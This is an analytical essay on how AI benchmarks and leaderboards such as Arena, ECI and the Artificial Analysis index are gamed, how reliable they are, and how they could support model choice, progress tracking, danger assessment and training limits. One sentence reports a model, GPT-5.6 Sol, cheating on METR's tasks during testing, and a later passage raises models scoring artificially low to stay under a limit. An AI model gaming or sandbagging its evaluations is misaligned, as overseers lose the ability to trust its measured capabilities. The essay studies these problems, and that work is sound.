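Companies also have unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined.

Access is a concern even when a test is secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024. FrontierMath results were some of the main evidence of o3's ability in that announcement. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but other developers had to trust that it hadn't.

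### A special version for voters

In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that did well on Arena was a different one, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". After complaints, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, which suggested that Meta had tuned it to win votes.

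Arena then tested the version that people could download. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post on X that put it in 32nd place.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. What Meta had not made clear was that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. Arena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", in a statement reproduced on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team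 had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

Supercomputer operators tune for HPL just as hard, but they run it on the machine that appears on the list. To do what Meta did, a centre would have to submit a result from hardware that its scientists could never use.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Meta tested many versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues tracked unnamed models on Arena from January to March 2025 and attributed 27 of them to Meta and ten to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's image leaderboard. Arena published scores only for models that developers released, so a company could test dozens of versions, release the best and never reveal the other scores.

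This raises scores partly through luck. A rating based on a limited number of votes is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the highest of several ratings is more likely to be one of the lucky ones. If N versions are equally good, the best of them will on average appear better than it is by

c × standard error,

where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Ratings in Singh and colleagues' own tests had margins of about 20 points either way, which means a standard error of about 10. With 27 identical versions, the luckiest would therefore gain about 20 points. Supercomputer operators also submit only their best run, but the machine really did reach that speed.

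Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. But the ranking still placed one copy above the other, and a company free to choose which score to publish would choose the higher one.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That shrinking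 is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck, because if a third of a model's votes date from the private test and the rest are new, only about a third of that part remains.

New votes do not remove real differences between versions, though. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena considers it a benefit that developers can find their best version this way. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely Arena's voters resemble a model's eventual users. The Llama 4 case suggests that developers can please voters with length and formatting that other users may not want.

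Both sides also have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Arena depends on developers for the models it ranks.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy:

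- A model that developers tested privately has a "preliminary" score until it has collected enough new votes after its release.
- A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different.
- Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired from the contests.

The second rule directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. But developers may still test several versions privately, and Arena gives the results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit developers to, for example, three versions at a time. Willison had criticised Arena's first response for skipping this point, since hidden scores encourage companies to game the ranking (Willison). Arena also gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models, so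 a company that tests more versions gets more of the kind of data that doubled the ArenaHard win rate.

### Choosing settings and results to report

Developers who test their own models can choose favourable conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, because the others did not run reliably on their systems. The effect was probably small. Epoch AI found that leaving out 16 such tasks changed one model's result by only 0.1 points, although a model that scored 75% on 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23 would score 71.6% on the full set. The software around the model matters more. In February 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its software and test environment and changed the limits on how much text a model could use, and the same models scored significantly higher.

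Companies also choose which tests to report, so they can leave out weaker results, as *GardenBench* (2026) points out. But some omissions are probably innocent. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Both tests are saturated, so the companies had little reason to report them, but a company could give the same reason for dropping a test where it had fallen behind.

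Ho and colleagues looked for signs of gaming in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They counted a benchmark as a target if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from the targets and once from the remaining benchmarks. If developers were training for the targets or reporting selectively, their models should look better on the first estimate. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence of this.

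That result counts against the view that AI scores come mostly from gaming, but it can't rule out a moderate amount of it. The researchers could not measure the effect directly, because putting the two estimates on the same scale required a common benchmark, and no benchmark could belong to both groups. Developers may also train for tests whose results they never publish, which would make the two groups look more alike.

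### Whether a suite is harder to game

A suite gives developers more targets. If a company inflates its score on one of nine equally weighted tests by ten points, the average rises by only 1.1. A profile of the separate scores would also make the inflation easier to notice, because the model would do unusually well on one test but not on similar ones. For instance, a model trained on Arena data would stand out on ArenaHard but not elsewhere.

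This protection is much weaker if developers aim at all the tests. Suppose contamination and targeted training add an average of three points to each test score, with a standard deviation of six points across tests. Averaging nine tests reduces the standard deviation to two points (six divided by the square root of nine), but the average gain is still three points, however many tests there are. If every company gains about the same amount, the ranking hardly changes but all the scores are too high.

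Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a pattern like this while measuring how fast AI prices are falling. To compare prices at equal quality, Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks linked older models to newer ones. Zhu then checked whether models from some years scored higher on any of these ten than their general capability would predict, which contamination could cause. The check could cover nine of the ten, and six showed this pattern. This doesn't prove contamination, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

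Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.998 across the 496 models Zhu could compare. The estimated fall in prices changed much more. With the simplest treatment of measurement error, the estimate dropped from 59% a year to 32%, a change of 0.51 a year in the logarithmic units Zhu uses. A second method gave a change of 0.40. (Zhu's *One Capability or Many* cites the same finding with a change of 0.49.) Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was only 0.17 and could have been due to chance.

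The order of the models and the price trend can behave so differently because the trend depends on how far apart the models are. The models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the suspect benchmarks. But removing those benchmarks roughly halved the difference in the logarithm of price associated with an extra standard deviation of capability, so the same improvement was worth less and the quality-adjusted price fell more slowly.

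Even the ranking may be less secure than the 0.998 correlation suggests. By Spearman's formula, that correlation across 496 models implies a typical shift of about nine places. A shift of that size is trivial in a list covering several years of models, but it would be enough to rearrange the top ten. The correlation alone does not show whether the leaders moved that much.

A suite also does little to stop selective reporting if its organisers rely on published results. In Zhu's data, developers had supplied 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks and 19% of those on the rest. HPCC avoided this problem by requiring operators to run every test. Artificial Analysis gets a similar benefit by running its tests itself, although developers can still train for them.

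Secret questions are a better defence against memorisation, and OpenAI now favours tests whose authors write the tasks privately. But a model can still cheat during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. Replacing the questions regularly also helps, because developers have less time to train for them, though new tasks can have new faults. SWE-bench Pro was itself a replacement, and OpenAI withdrew its support within months.

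## Which decisions a single AI score can support

People use AI scores to choose a model, track progress, judge whether a model is dangerous and, more recently, propose limits on development. The same scores can be reliable enough for one purpose but not for another. For example, the benchmarks Zhu suspected of contamination affected the estimated price trend much more than the order of the models.

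### Choosing a model

Buyers want to know how a model will do on their own work, which no public test matches exactly. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) checked how well public scores predict performance on routine office tasks, such as finding lines in a text file, summarising a spreadsheet and querying a database. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 model configurations on 19 kinds of task. The names, numbers and files changed with every attempt, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Most configurations made 4,560 attempts.

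The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests, included scores for 24 of the models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. The table shows the largest disagreements and the models at the top and bottom.

| Model | Index score | Index rank | Success on office tasks | Office rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 | 45 | 1 | 88.2% | 1 |
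| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 39 | 2 | 67.6% | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 30 | 7 (tied) | 59.9% | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 11 (tied) | 71.6% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 18 (tied) | 73.4% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 23 | 75.8% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 24 | 10.5% | 24 |

Roig concludes that the index is an unreliable guide to this kind of work, but gives no correlation. The published scores for the 24 models give a correlation of 0.56. It rises to 0.86 without Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which cause most of the disagreement. Haiku's index score was an estimate, so its true rank may have been higher.

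The index identified the best model, but it was less useful to a buyer who wanted a smaller one. Going by the index, that buyer would have chosen Qwen3 32B with reasoning over Llama 3.3 70B, and got a model that succeeded less often and wrote six times as much text per task.

τ²-Bench Telecom, one of the ten tests in the index, measures how well a model uses software tools in customer service. It predicted results on the office tasks much less well than the whole index did, even though it seems closer to that work. Across the 18 models with scores on everything, its correlation with the office tasks is 0.06, compared with 0.58 for the index. A buyer who relied on this test alone to choose a model for office work would have been choosing almost at random.

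The study has several limits. Kamiwaza is building the benchmark that Roig used, so it has an interest in showing that existing ones are inadequate. Only one of the models was closed, and none is near the frontier now. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests in its index and now gives a quarter of the weight to knowledge work, so the current version might predict office tasks better.

Roig's results show why a profile can be more useful than either kind of score. Llama 4 Maverick succeeded on 74.6% of all attempts and Qwen3 14B, without reasoning, on 58.7%. When the task was to count the customers in a spreadsheet and average their ages, Maverick succeeded 201 times out of 240 and Qwen3 14B only once. But on one of the database tasks, Qwen3 14B succeeded all 240 times and Maverick only 131. A company that needed only that database task would have done better with Qwen3 14B, despite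 its lower total. This is a small-scale example of Dongarra's point about job mixes.

But a profile of several scores helps only if the tests measure what their names suggest. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measure what they are meant to, and only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

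A buyer can avoid much of this by using an index to shortlist models and then testing those models on real work. Roig suggests 60 attempts per task for each candidate and another 180 for the best two or three. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points after 60 attempts and 6 after 240.

Some buyers can use more than one model. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated that sending each question to the model most likely to get it right would reduce errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. This is an upper limit, because no real system can choose perfectly. But even an imperfect system needs information about what each model is good at, which a total score leaves out.

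### Following progress

An index that links many tests is the natural tool for tracking progress, because models eventually score close to the maximum on any single test. Epoch AI used its index, ECI, to check whether progress had sped up. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new high between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the point where the lines meet, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

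The speed-up is fairly well supported, but its size and date are much less certain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines beat one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the criterion. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. METR's time horizons give a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI also did not compare its two lines with a smooth curve, on which progress would accelerate continuously, with no turning point. Any figure for the size also depends on ECI points being equal steps, which Lewis disputes.

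Another measure gives a very different date. Developers first train a model to predict text (*pretraining*), then train it further, largely by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful answers. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

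The two dates are compatible because the 2024 speed-up roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, whose gains came largely from reinforcement learning, a stage that pretraining loss does not include. It is therefore better to date a speed-up by comparing several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four, including ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests.

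Indexes can also show whether one group is keeping up with another. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that test language models. For each paper they could score, they compared the best model it tested with the best model available at the time of the tests. The median paper was 10.45 ECI points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

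Most papers do not give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave median gaps from 3.8 to 14.8 points, and the median was 3.5 points for the 746 papers with a stated test date and a usable score. The researchers repeated the analysis with Arena's ratings and the Artificial Analysis index, and the gap was positive and growing with all three measures and every assumed delay.

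That is good evidence about the direction, but the size of a gap can depend on small details. In a separate comparison, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far a tested model trailed a stronger one from the same family released within 90 days of it. The median gap was 12.63 points. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, reduced the median to 8.54, because most of the papers in the comparison depended on one pair of models that no longer fell within the 90 days.

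### Judging danger

A model can be dangerous because of one strong ability, and averaging that ability with weaker ones hides it. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten tests, one of which measures how well a model finds flaws in software. Model E scores 50 on every test. Model F scores 95 on that test and 40 on the other nine, so its average is 45.5. The index ranks E higher, but F is much more useful to someone who wants to break into a computer system.

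Models with equal total scores can differ on specific tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index in September, but OpenAI's launch table showed Astra clearly ahead at exploiting known software flaws.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by setting a separate threshold t for each dangerous ability and treating the model as dangerous if

sⱼ > tⱼ for at least one ability j,

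where sⱼ is the model's score on that ability. This rule uses a profile but needs no weights, so a model cannot make up for being good at hacking by being bad at chemistry. The disadvantage is that more tests produce more false alarms. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to closer testing.

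A total still has some use as an early warning. Because AI scores tend to rise together, a high total is a reason to run more specific tests. But a low total is a poor reason to skip them, since a specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its field.

Ordinary benchmark scores can also underestimate danger because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Real attempts are not fully independent, and on some tasks a model fails every time. Still, when Fowler and colleagues allowed several attempts per model and assumed a perfect judge would pick out the right answer, the reduction in errors grew from 54% to 82%. Office workers rarely have such a judge, but an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked.

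Failure on a test is weaker evidence than success, because the model may only have needed better instructions. On one of Roig's database tasks, the smallest Qwen3 model, with reasoning off, succeeded about once in 30 attempts. After Roig gave one column a clearer name and told the models to look up the database's structure first, the same model succeeded 26 times in 30. Test settings matter for the same reason, but many papers omit them. In Gringras and Salahshoor's sample, only 21.2% of the full papers about models capable of reasoning reported whether reasoning was on. Anyone claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability should report at least that setting.

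### Setting limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for "common limits" that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki proposed that perplexity, together with other measurements, could help decide when developers should stop.

Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

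loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

OpenAI measures this on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between those two losses, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but less than five months at the pace since February 2026.

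Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure by changing the training or the test format, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

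Data from past models support the first objection. The table lists the losses and the scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, both taken from oaoage, alongside Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

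A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model on both indexes. Loss also failed to track capability among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on the company's index rose from 130 to 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behave similarly, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving the recent pace of 15.5 points a year would bring it close to the pace before 2024. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, especially since developers would put more effort into everything the limit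 did not cover.

A common limit also requires companies to measure loss on the same scale. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of Kaplan's curve and OpenAI's can be compared. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 25%. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, so its loss per token is only 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would still have to use the same text, and somebody would have to keep it secret.

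Kaplan would instead use several measures, including, according to oaoage, overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports a small set of such measures: the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Both companies would have to obey whatever limit they agreed on, so neither is a neutral judge of the best measure.

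The European Union's AI Act already combines a single number with a longer list of criteria. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and places such a model under stricter rules. (LineShine would need about 53 days to perform that many operations at its HPL speed.) The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

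Relying on the threshold alone would lead to serious mistakes. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 and that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴. Only GPT-4 is over the threshold, yet its ECI is 126 and Kimi's is 145. Developers have learned to train stronger models with the same number of operations. Perplexity would reflect part of that improvement, which is why one reader quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it "directionally much better than just compute".

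There is still a good case for a simple rule. A developer can work out the number of operations from its chips and schedule before training starts, and an inspector can check the calculation against the same records. Under the Act, a developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold. Most capability tests can't be used that early, because they need a finished model. A rule based only on general criteria would leave developers guessing whether it applied to them, and a composite index would be too unstable. After Artificial Analysis revised its index in September, for example, a legal threshold of 60 points would no longer have covered Fable 5.1, although the model had not changed.

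A limit that only triggers a closer look does not have to rank models accurately. The limit could be set on operations or perplexity, with separate tests for dangerous abilities to catch models such as o3 that a perplexity limit would miss. Outsiders would have to run those tests and check for artificially low scores, because developers would gain from staying under the limit rather than from inflating their scores as they do on a leaderboard.
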